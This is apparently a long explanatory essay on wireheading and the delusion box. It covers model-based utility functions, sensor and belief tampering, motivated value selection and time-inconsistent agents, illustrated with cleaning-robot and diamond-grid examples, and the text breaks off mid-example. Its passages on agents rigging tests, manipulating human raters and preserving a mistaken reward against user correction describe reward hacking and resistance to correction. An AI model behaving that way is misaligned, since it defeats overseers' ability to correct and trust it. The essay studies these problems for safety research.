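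The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent has already seen the current value of s when it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's framework, the agent sends each action before it receives the observation for that step. With that order, only two guesses in four are safe and the average is 0.75, which is still better than 0.5.

Hibbard compares leaving the box off with keeping it on, but the agent could also turn it off only when s takes its new value, then back on for the next three steps. It would lose nothing, because s cannot change during those steps. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not delude itself, but this utility function gives it a reason to look at the world only once every four steps.

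### Two reasons to refuse the box

An agent with a model-based utility function can have two reasons to refuse the delusion box. Forged readings are worthless to it if its model represents them as forged, and real readings may help it act well.

Forged readings are worthless for the same reason that a taped camera gave the cleaning robot no information about the floor. While the box is on, the model predicts that the sensors will show c and d whatever the hidden state is, so the readings don't change the agent's probabilities for the hidden variables.

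That holds only because the history records the agent's actions. Hibbard therefore sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau. Their reinforcement learner and goal-seeker, which delude themselves, have utility functions that leave out the agent's actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, say the main advantage of utility functions over rewards is that they can include the agent's actions in the goal.

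Hibbard's proof relies on real readings being useful. He argues that agents have to keep observing the world to "sharpen the probabilities" in the formula for u(h). A cleaning robot shows how this differs from the argument about forged readings. Suppose taping the camera no longer reduces utility. As before, a clean floor is worth 1, and scrubbing reduces utility by 0.2 and cleans a dirty floor with probability 0.9. The robot can scrub once a day.

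| How often the floor is dirty | Daily value with a clear camera | Daily value with a taped camera |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all days, at random | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Every day | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A picture of a clean floor adds nothing to the robot's score. If the floor is dirty on random days, a robot with a clear camera scrubs only when it needs to. With a taped camera, its best policy is to scrub every day, which wastes effort on clean floors. If the floor is dirty every day, the robot scrubs daily either way, so covering the camera wastes no extra effort.

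Sharper probabilities do not raise expected utility by themselves. Suppose the robot thinks the floor is clean with probability 0.5 and its brush is broken, so it cannot scrub. Its expected utility is 0.5. If it looks, it finds a clean floor half the time, so the average is still 0.5. Looking helps only if the robot might act differently because of what it sees. This condition holds in Hibbard's examples because the agent has to make a guess at every step.

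Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using causal diagrams. If an observation can affect an agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. Such an agent might wipe its lens or point its camera at the dirt. Hibbard also suggests that model-based utility may motivate agents to improve their ability to observe. The delusion box can't make observations more informative, because altering a signal never does. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* cites this standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality.

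### A theorem about forged readings

The argument from forged readings also has a formal version, which Everitt and Hutter prove in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the state into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. If the utility function depends only on the inner state x, the value of an action a is

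V(a) = Σ over x of B(x | a) · u(x)

where B(x | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to x. The condition of the sensors does not appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by distorting them. The proof takes three lines and does not require a random world or any use for information. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they thought that a similar argument applied to both.

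The theorem requires utility to ignore the sensors, because sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a utility function that equals the reward signal after any distortion. It is formally a function of the state, but an agent that maximizes it will seek a state in which the signal is always 1. A designer who gives the cleaning robot the goal "the camera shows a clean floor" has also written a utility function over states, and the robot will use the tape on the camera to achieve it.

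If a utility function depends only slightly on the sensors, so that distorting them can change the utility of a state by at most ε, then an agent can gain at most ε by distorting them. This incentive is small, but it could still determine whether the agent tampers if tampering took almost no resources.

### When the agent no longer needs to look

Hibbard concedes that his argument fails in a deterministic world. Once an agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can calculate what will happen without observing it, so continued observation doesn't increase its utility. Without the random flips in his first example, the agent could turn the box on permanently after a few real readings and still guess r correctly at every step. Its utility would be 1 whether the box was on or off.

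The forged readings would still be worthless, so the agent would have no reason to turn the box on either. It would be indifferent, and because the planning rule does not specify how to break ties, any small side effect could decide its choice. For example, the agent would use the box if that saved electricity, but not if turning it on took any effort. Everitt and Hutter argue that self-delusion normally takes deliberate action and some effort, so an agent with no incentive for it is unlikely to delude itself, although it could still do it inadvertently.

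An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its sensors. If a leaf landed on the camera of the robot whose floor is dirty every day, the robot would leave it there, which could matter to people who rely on the same camera to check the robot's work. The robot whose floor is dirty on random days would remove the leaf if doing so reduced its utility by less than the 0.10 a day that a clear view adds.

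*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so agents can never learn to predict it perfectly. This rules out the strictly deterministic case, but randomness alone does not make every observation useful. In Hibbard's second example, the world is random, yet the agent can ignore its sensor for three out of every four steps. Observation also loses its value when the agent has no decisions left to make. For example, a delivery robot gains nothing by watching a parcel it can no longer affect, even if the street is unpredictable.

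### The dogs and the drugs

People can avoid deluding themselves, so Hibbard looked to his own motives for a method that an artificial agent could use. He writes that because he wants the dogs in his kitchen to be well, he will act to avoid delusions that would keep him from modeling their condition accurately. A faked video of contented dogs would not satisfy him if he knew that it was fake, and it might keep him from noticing that one of them was ill. He turned the second of these points into a proof.

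In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard also writes that he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because his world model predicts that he would then stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values both now, so he counts their loss as a bad consequence.

This argument is different because the drug would change his goals as well as his view of the world. It is closer to a separate proof in his original paper that an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function, although Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that he shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification.

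The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related question in 1974 with his experience machine, which would give a person the most pleasant delusions but leave them useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter remark that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine and an agent with utility over states would not. Many people say they would refuse, which is some evidence that human values concern more than experiences. But people who love their families sometimes become addicted, so caring about the world does not reliably protect a person from such choices. Hibbard arrived at a plausible design through introspection, and he needed his two examples to show that it could work.

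### How far the examples reach

Hibbard admits that he demonstrates his approach with examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. Everitt and colleagues likewise write that he shows only "in specific cases" how model-based utility functions solve the delusion box problem.

Hibbard's two examples are also unusually favorable, because the agent's actions do not affect the hidden variables and its utility depends on guessing one of them correctly. The agent is therefore scored on what it knows, much like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, which gives it an obvious reason to keep its sensors working. Most designers want an agent to change the world, as a cleaning robot does. For such an agent, the value of an accurate sensor depends on how much its readings improve the agent's choices, which Hibbard's examples do not test.

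Later work has supplied some of the missing generality. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* contains the theorem about utility functions that ignore the sensors, but it covers only a single action. Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's idea as a reward computed from the agent's belief state and give conditions under which it works. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it is making progress on its task. Their diamond-pushing agent can satisfy both conditions. It starts with a clear view and can later remove the fake diamonds from its view, so a model must track the real diamonds to predict what the agent will see. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Hibbard's work among several proposals for new utility functions in agents like AIXI. Its authors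 believe they are the first to formulate a general class of such functions rigorously and to show how to define optimal policies for it.

Hibbard's approach also needs an accurate model. In his 2013 note, Hibbard responds that an inaccurate model would cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry one's hair with it. That is a good reason to want accurate models, but it does not make errors about sensors harmless. An agent could identify pistols correctly and still be wrong about its own camera, like the robot whose model ignored the possibility of a picture over the lens.

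## If modeled states are inferred from observations, is anything different?

An agent with a model-based utility function computes its belief state from its history h and its expected utility from that belief state, so E[U(s) | h] is a function of h. It may therefore seem that the agent could still raise its score by forging what goes into the history.

The cleaning robot shows how much of this objection is right. Its floor is dirty at the start, and scrubbing works with probability 0.9. Leaving aside the penalties for acting, a designer could replace the floor-based utility function with a list that never mentions the floor:

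| What the robot did | What the camera showed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dirty | 0 |
| Scrubbed | Clean | 1 |
| Scrubbed | Dirty | 0 |
| Taped | Clean | 0 |
| Scrubbed and taped | Clean | 0.9 |

A robot that maximized these scores would make the same choices as one that maximized the expected utility of the floor. In that sense the objection is correct, and a model-based utility function is one kind of function of histories. But the three rows where the camera shows "clean" all have different scores. A utility function over observations alone would have to give them the same score. The scores in the list can differ because the list, like the model, accounts for the robot's actions.

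### Dewey's observation-utility maximizer

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that score histories directly. He objected that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not what people want from them. His observation-utility maximizer, or O-maximizer, has a function U that assigns a number to a complete history H, from the first step to the last. After a history h, the value of an action a is

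Σ over H of P(H | ha) · U(H)

where the probabilities assume that the agent will choose its later actions in the same way. Despite the name, U can depend on actions as well as observations. A reinforcement learner is the special case in which U adds up the rewards recorded in H. Dewey's critics doubted that the other cases were really different.

Tim Tyler (2011) posted the paper to an online discussion group, where Curt Welch asked whether Dewey understood that he was describing reinforcement-learning machines. In an exchange with Dewey, Tyler argued that a reinforcement learner could be made to do anything an O-maximizer does. The designer would give it false memories of a time before it was switched on, in which it was rewarded only for the desired response to each sequence of observations. If it learned as well as AIXI, it would then give the desired responses.

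Hibbard made a similar point by defining a reward that is 0 until the last step and then equals the O-maximizer's utility, so that maximizing one means maximizing the other. Dewey replied that a reward is part of the observation and comes from the environment, so defining a number as a reward doesn't make it one.

Welch had a more physical version of the objection. Any real O-maximizer contains hardware that calculates its utility, and that hardware can be seen as a rewarder, with the rest of the machine as a reinforcement learner that might tamper with it. Dewey answered that a reward maximizer and an O-maximizer evaluate such tampering differently. Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its utility function to return 1 forever. A reward maximizer would make the change because it predicts high rewards afterward. An O-maximizer evaluates the change with its current utility function, which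 assigns 0 to a dirty floor, so the change gains it nothing.

Later work supports Dewey on this point. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless to its goals if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. They also concluded that this ability is harmful otherwise.

Tyler's argument about false memories shows only that two kinds of agent can produce the same behavior over a finite period, given suitable training. The memories would have to cover every sequence of observations up to some length, so the designer would already need a complete list of correct responses.

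Tyler's stronger argument was that utility maximizers face a more obvious problem, fake utility. He asked how a designer could tell a system to maximize temperature and not some proxy or perception of temperature. Scoring histories does not answer that question, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also scores its history and still forges its observations. Dewey acknowledged in the exchange that his account of wireheading was unconvincing and needed work.

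### Paying for a single policy

Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function that prevents tampering exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, and a deterministic policy never chooses at random.

The proof constructs a reward function that takes the full record of actions and observations as input. At each step, it gives reward only if the agent has followed the policy so far. In the example with the diamonds and the fake pictures, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, then walks right, then stops. An agent that goes for the fake diamonds leaves this route and loses its reward, however many diamonds then appear in its view. The policy has to be deterministic because if it sometimes chose actions at random, the record could not show whether the agent had followed it.

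Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is of little practical use. To write the reward function, the designer must already know the policy, and it would usually be easier to program the agent to follow it. Designers want a reward function that recognizes when the task is done and an agent that finds its own way of doing it. A suitable policy may not even exist, because in a random or unfamiliar environment no policy can do the task reliably unless the observations carry some information about the environment. The construction also protects only the inputs to the reward function. If the agent manages to install a new reward function, the old one no longer determines the agent's reward.

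The same trick works for any behavior. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that every policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following it. A robot that tapes over its camera every morning maximizes some function of its history, and so does one that spins in circles. So the fact that a model-based utility function is a function of histories implies nothing about how an agent will behave.

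### What the model adds

The model cannot add information, because identical histories always produce the same belief state. Different histories can also produce the same belief state. For example, a robot that scrubbed the floor at nine and one that scrubbed it at ten may hold the same beliefs about the floor at noon. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a history-based reward can capture any task that a reward based on belief states can.

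The model's advantage is that the designer has to write less. The cleaning robot has four actions and its camera has two readings, which makes eight combinations per step and more than a billion possible histories after ten steps. A list would need a score for each history. With a world model, the designer writes only two numbers, 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and the agent derives the scores for histories from them.

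It also derives scores for histories that the designer never thought of. Suppose somebody leaves a poster of a clean floor on a stand, and the robot discovers that it can park in front of the poster. The designer's list has no entry for this. A robot whose model predicts what its camera will show there can work out that the picture is no evidence about the floor, and the score follows without any change to the utility function. The designer relies on what the agent has learned instead of listing histories.

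### Two worlds with the same history

If two worlds produce the same history, the agent has the same beliefs in both and gives both the same score. Improving the model's predictions cannot remove this limit.

Suppose the robot enters a room in which the floor looks clean. Either the floor is clean, or a perfect fake hides a dirty one. The fake changes correctly when the robot moves, wipes its lens or scrubs, so no test can expose it. Before looking, the robot considers the real floor 999 times as likely as the fake. Bayes' rule in terms of odds then gives

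odds after looking = 999 · P(h | real) / P(h | fake) = 999 · 1 = 999

The robot assigns a probability of 0.999 to the floor being clean, and its score is also 0.999. The correct score is 1 if the clean floor is real and 0 if it is fake. A million more observations would change neither the odds nor the score, because each is equally likely in both cases and so multiplies the odds by 1.

Observation can correct a bad prior about imperfect fakes, but not about perfect ones. If an imperfect fake has a 1 percent chance of flickering at each look, then every look without a flicker divides the odds against a fake by 0.99. Those odds are about 2,700 to 1 after 100 such looks and about 152,000 to 1 after 500. A single flicker would show that it is a fake.

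This affects the robot's actions as well as its beliefs. Like the tape, a fake that the robot knowingly makes is worth nothing to it. But suppose an unfamiliar switch on the wall either starts a machine that cleans the floor or projects a perfect fake over the dirt, and nothing the robot can observe will ever show which. Pressing it has a penalty of 0.05. If the robot's prior odds are 999 to 1 in favor of the machine, pressing is worth 0.999 − 0.05 = 0.949, against 0.70 for scrubbing, so the robot presses. If they are 1 to 999, pressing is worth −0.049, so the robot scrubs. The choice changes at odds of 3 to 1. Two robots with the same utility function and experience can therefore differ in whether they press a switch that fools them, purely because of their priors.

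Under AIXI's prior, odds of 999 to 1 mean that the program for the fake is about ten bits longer than the program for the real floor. A world with a clean floor plausibly takes less code to describe than one with a dirty floor and an elaborate projection, but the exact difference depends on which programming language the designer chooses. If the two worlds are separate programs, Hibbard's agent keeps only the more probable one, so it scores the floor at 1 and ignores the possibility of a fake.

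### AIXI with other goals

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter show how to give AIXI almost any goal that depends on its history, by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning roughly that events far in the future can change the utility only slightly.

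Without some condition of this kind, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing it is worth nothing, so no policy is best. Discounting prevents this. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and utility per step lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. A discounted sum of model-based utilities meets the condition for the same reason.

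Wyeth and Hutter also have to deal with programs that stop making predictions at some point, which AIXI cannot weed out in advance. The missing probability can be read as the agent's chance of dying, in which case the designer has to assign a utility to histories that end. In their example, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance at each step that the interaction ends. If each step counts half as much as the last, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. The missing probability can also be read as ignorance. The agent then assumes the worst continuation, though Wyeth and Hutter say ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

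Neither reading helps with the perfect fake, since the utility function still takes only the history as its input. Optimality is also a weaker guarantee here than it seems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, rather than reward in each one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier result that some universal priors are bad enough to keep AIXI from ever converging to the best behavior. With such a prior, AIXI may stick to a mediocre policy as long as it yields a tolerable reward. Wyeth and Hutter write that convergence guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general.

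### What an agent can learn about rewards it cannot perceive

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy (2019) asked when an agent can learn to pursue something it does not see. Her example is a donor in Dominica who pays to save a life in Africa and may never see the result.

She begins with a case in which learning is impossible. An agent has two actions and a sensor that always gives the same reading. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The first step is always worth ½. Since every history looks the same, the agent never finds out which action is better. If it starts out considering both possibilities equally likely, it expects ½ per step whatever it does.

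Kosoy measures the loss by regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the uninformed agent expects a total of ½ / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The informed agent gets ½ + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5.

A model-based utility function replaces the hidden reward with its expected value given the history. This leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, but the new reward is ½ at every step, even for the informed agent, so both agents now get 5 and the regret is 0. By its own score, the uninformed agent performs perfectly, although it misses almost half of what it could achieve. The utility of states and the function of histories that stands in for it therefore rank policies identically, but only the first can be used to measure what the agent loses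 through ignorance.

Kosoy's remedy is to restrict which goals a designer may set. She defines a state by the probability of every observation after every possible sequence of actions. Two situations with the same probabilities count as one state and receive the same reward. The reward must also be continuous, and the reward for a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end eventually and whose average result equals the reward of the starting state.

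The experiment may destroy what the agent values. Kosoy imagines a box in which an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips by pulling levers on the outside. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the machinery move at random and ruins the paperclips. To have any paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time, but it can still learn which levers work by looking occasionally.

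Under Kosoy's restriction, the cleaning robot's designer can reward a clean floor without rewarding a taped camera, because lifting the tape produces different observations, which makes them different states. But the designer cannot express a preference for a clean floor over a perfect fake, because the two are the same state by definition. This is a substantial limitation if the designer cares about the floor itself and not about every test one could run on it.

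In return, Kosoy can prove that an agent learns. Her theorem covers an agent that sees the full state but does not know how the state determines the reward, such as a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can weigh a ball to find out. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average regret per step shrinks to zero, roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example above). With visible rewards, the corresponding bound shrinks faster, with the square root. The theorem's bound grows when experiments take longer, and the proof assumes that the agent cannot make irreversible mistakes.

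Agents need suitable methods of exploration to benefit from such experiments. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalized tasks in which the agent cannot always observe its reward. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, which means they start with a high estimate of an untried action's value, try the action, and lower the estimate if the reward is lower than expected. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) points out that this can fail when the agent cannot always see its reward, because the agent may settle on poor behavior without exploring enough to resolve its uncertainty.

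Some reasonable goals fall outside Kosoy's restriction. A bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its own body to save a client. If every history after the robot's destruction looks the same to it, they all count as one state with one reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer those in which the client survives. A designer can lift the restriction and reward the client's survival directly, but according to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, there is then "no learnability or regret analysis". The robot would act on its prior about what happens after its destruction and could never correct that prior. Kosoy suggests giving the agent an external advisor who already knows something about such outcomes. She thinks it plausible that one could then prove the agent learns, but leaves the proof to future work.

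## Can the agent corrupt its beliefs or its world model instead of its sensors?

An agent with a model-based utility function computes its score from its beliefs about the world, so it might try to raise the score by changing those beliefs instead of the world. It could manipulate the evidence it receives, steer itself toward a world model that gives a higher score, or edit the model directly. Whether it has an incentive to do this depends on how it forms its beliefs and which model it uses to evaluate the results.

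### Rigging the evidence

Suppose a cleaning robot considers its floor equally likely to be clean or dirty, and it can run a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Half the time the test will report "clean", raising the robot's belief that the floor is clean to 0.9, and half the time it will report "dirty", lowering that belief to 0.1. Before the test, the robot therefore expects its later belief to average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as its current belief.

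The robot cannot change this average by rigging the test, as long as it knows what it did:

| Test | Chance of "clean" | Belief after "clean" | Belief after "dirty" | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent accurate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reports "clean" for 90% of clean floors and 60% of dirty ones | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always reports "clean" | 1.00 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

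A rigged test brings good news more often, but the news then counts for less. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the general proof. For any claim c and any observation that will turn out to be either o or not o, the average future belief in c is

P(c | o) · P(o) + P(c | not o) · P(not o) = P(c and o) + P(c and not o) = P(c)

This result is called "conservation of expected evidence". Armstrong compares it to the philosopher van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly the idea that an agent that knows what probabilities it will assign later should assign them now.

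The expected utility E[U(s) | h] obeys the same rule because it is a weighted average of the agent's beliefs. A designer who scores beliefs in some other way can lose this protection. Suppose the robot gets 1 if its belief in a clean floor is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. A perfect test is then worth 0.5. A less accurate test can be worth more, even if the robot updates its beliefs correctly. If the test reports "clean" for every clean floor and a quarter of the dirty ones, it reports "clean" with probability 0.625. That report brings the belief to exactly 0.8, so the test is worth 0.625.

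### When future observations choose the model

The equality also requires the agent to use the same probabilities for predicting its observations and for interpreting them. Hibbard's agent does not do this. It keeps only the most probable program, λ(h), and computes u(h) with the program that best explains the whole history, including future observations. Those observations can therefore change which model is used to score them.

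Suppose the robot has two models of a spot under the sofa that its camera can't see. The spot is dirty in one and clean in the other. The evidence so far gives the dirty model a weight of 0.52 and the clean model 0.48. The robot can take one action. Scrubbing has a penalty of 0.2 and works with probability 0.9, and tests have no penalty. A rigged test returns "clean" for every clean spot and for 90 percent of dirty ones.

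| Action | Expected score if the robot keeps only the likelier model | Expected score if it keeps both |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.48 |
| Run the 90 percent accurate test | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Run the rigged test | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Scrub | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A robot that keeps only the more likely model uses the dirty model, which gives the rigged test a 0.9 probability of reporting "clean". If it does, the clean model's weight stays at 0.48 and the dirty model's falls to 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.468. The clean model is then more likely, so the robot adopts it and its score becomes 1. The robot therefore prefers the rigged test to scrubbing, even though the spot is dirty and will stay dirty according to its current model.

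If the robot keeps both models and weights them, as AIXI weights its programs, no test changes its expected score, and it scrubs. The problem does not arise in Hibbard's two examples because his proofs assume the agent has already learned an accurate model.

### Hibbard's later treatment

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a more general problem of inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. The book introduces a utility function with two arguments, u(hₘ, h), where the agent learns its model from the history hₘ and uses that model to score the history h. If the robot fixes hₘ at the present moment while it plans, it scores every outcome with the dirty model, so the rigged test is worth 0 and the robot scrubs.

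But the robot will adopt new models as observations come in, so its plans assume a model it may soon drop. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, examines a similar conflict for an agent that learns its utilities from people. The agent's model simulates how people at one time would rate events at another time, and the designer must choose which people do the rating.

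- If the agent uses people as they are at each moment, it can follow human values as they change. But it also gains by changing people so that they are easier to please.
- If all the calculations behind a decision use people at one fixed date, the agent gains nothing by changing them. But its definition moves that date forward over time, while its plans treat the date as constant. It may therefore choose to remove the part of its definition that moves the date.

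Hibbard still uses people's ratings at each moment but gives a value of 0 to any action that raises the ratings by changing the people. To detect such actions, the agent compares how people before the action and people at later times would rate the same events. Hibbard offers three alternative conditions for an action to pass: these ratings never rise, their average change is not positive, or their trend is not upward.

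The choice of condition can determine whether an action passes. Suppose the ratings differ by −0.2, +0.1 and +0.05 at three successive steps. The average change is negative, so the action passes on that condition, but it fails the other two. An action could also fail even though the robot had manipulated nobody. For example, if clean floors led people to care more about cleanliness, they would rate the same floors higher than before.

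The agent also has to generalize from past actions that received a 0 to future actions it should avoid. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

### Motivated value selection

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says that one case of this inconsistency is what Armstrong calls "motivated value selection", in which an agent that is still learning its values manipulates the process to suit its current ones. In Armstrong's example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

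Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, evenly divided values, so that each cake or death is worth half a point. If it asks, it will produce one cake or three deaths with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. A designer can correct this by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it will hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

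This correction fails if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. With an ordinary factual question, a Bayesian agent that could predict a reliable answer would already believe it. Armstrong requires the same of values under what he calls "conservation of expected ethics", which says that no action may change the agent's expected probability that a given utility function is correct.

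An agent that meets even this requirement can still gain by avoiding information about which utility function is right. Suppose it can make three of one item and only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it makes three of the easy item, which has a 0.5 chance of being the right one, its expected score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source would tell it that the right item is the hard one to make, it would make one item and score 1, so it avoids the source. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because listening would leave the average probability of each utility function at 0.5. Armstrong fixes the problem by requiring the equality to hold given any fact, such as which item is easy to make. He says it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

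He also proposes an agent that receives compensation when its values change. When it switches from utility function u to v, it subtracts the amount of v it expects to achieve and adds the amount of u it would have expected without the switch. If these amounts are 4 and 10, its new utility is v − 4 + 10, which has an expected value of 10, the same as if it had kept u. The agent then has no reason to seek or resist the switch. But Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now, and that it might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

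### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for incentives of this kind. The diagrams show an agent's decisions as squares, the utilities it maximizes as diamonds and all other variables as circles. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows run into a decision from the information the agent has when making it.

An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the agent's decisions to a utility. With a camera-based score, the tape lies on such a path because the decision to tape the lens affects the image, which affects the score. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

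Everitt and colleagues write each observation as o = O(s; θ), where θ describes how the observation depends on the task-relevant features of the state. Sensor tampering, which they call tampering with the reward function's input, means pushing θ outside its intended range. They refer to task features because a picture placed in front of a lens doesn't change how the camera works, but it does stop the image from depending on the floor.

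The agent's need for information discourages tampering only if the agent and the reward function share a camera. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see what it is doing.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's proposal as a belief-based reward. Such a reward makes the world model a possible target for tampering, because the model determines which belief state results from a given history.

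A belief state may be just a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the floor is clean in state 1 and dirty in state 2, and the reward equals the first number in the list. If a robot replaces the first model with the second, the same reward function rewards it for a dirty floor. Both models may predict the robot's observations equally well. The change could come from tampering or from ordinary further training, and it would be harder to notice in a neural network, whose internal numbers are unlabeled.

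An agent whose model or reward function changes may later pursue something different from what it pursues now. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and compare two kinds of agent. Both use their present model and reward function to score the future:

- A TI-considering agent expects that its later model will guide its later actions. Because it wants those actions to serve its present objective, it may have a reason to preserve the present model. This is Claim 8. The agent could also accept a new model if it changed the reward function to match.
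- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would guide all its future actions. No path leads from a future model to the reward it is maximizing, so it has no reason to influence that model. This is Claim 9.

### Rocks and diamonds

The grid on which an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area shows how the two kinds of agent differ. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the reward function can change. The grid also contains rocks, and the reward is

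θ₁ · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ · (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by stepping on a special square.

| Agent | Best behavior by its own objective |
|---|---|
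| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both numbers to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor uses the special squares, and collects diamonds |

The TI-considering agent does not tamper with the numbers, but it preserves the designer's mistake. An agent that protected its world model in the same way might resist training that would correct the model. A TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction but has no reason to protect a good model from accidents. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice depends on whether guarding against accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

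The learning algorithm may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring, even if its designers never chose between the two. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which evaluates an action partly by what the agent actually does next, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

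TI-ignoring planning would also stop the robot from rigging the test under the sofa, since the robot would score the result with its current model, in which the spot is certainly dirty. But for the same reason, an unrigged test would also be worth 0. A robot that keeps only one model and ignores future changes to it has no reason to find out that the model is wrong.

### What the claims require

Claims 8 and 9 assume that the reward function is fixed and that the world model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the model, the agent might want to change it to influence them. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

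Even when Claim 9 holds, it shows only that the agent won't tamper with its model. The reward function must still interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent could seek out ones that the function misinterprets. Because a TI-ignoring agent doesn't tamper with its model, the relation between states and belief states remains stable, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that the belief states are interpretable "at least in principle". They leave it to experiments to determine whether designers can make agents' beliefs transparent.

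They also suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is done, which would encourage it to produce clear evidence. The rule that rewarded the robot at a belief of 0.8 was of this kind, and it gave the robot a reason to make its test worse. Raising the threshold reduces the problem. At 0.99, the best rigged test is worth 0.505, barely more than the 0.5 for a perfect test.

### Rewards as evidence about utility

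So far the designer has had to write the utility or reward function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. A person observes the state s and gives a reward equal to the state's true utility. This reward may be distorted before it reaches the agent, and the agent uses the reward it receives as evidence about which utility function is the true one.

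This alone does not stop the agent from tampering. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

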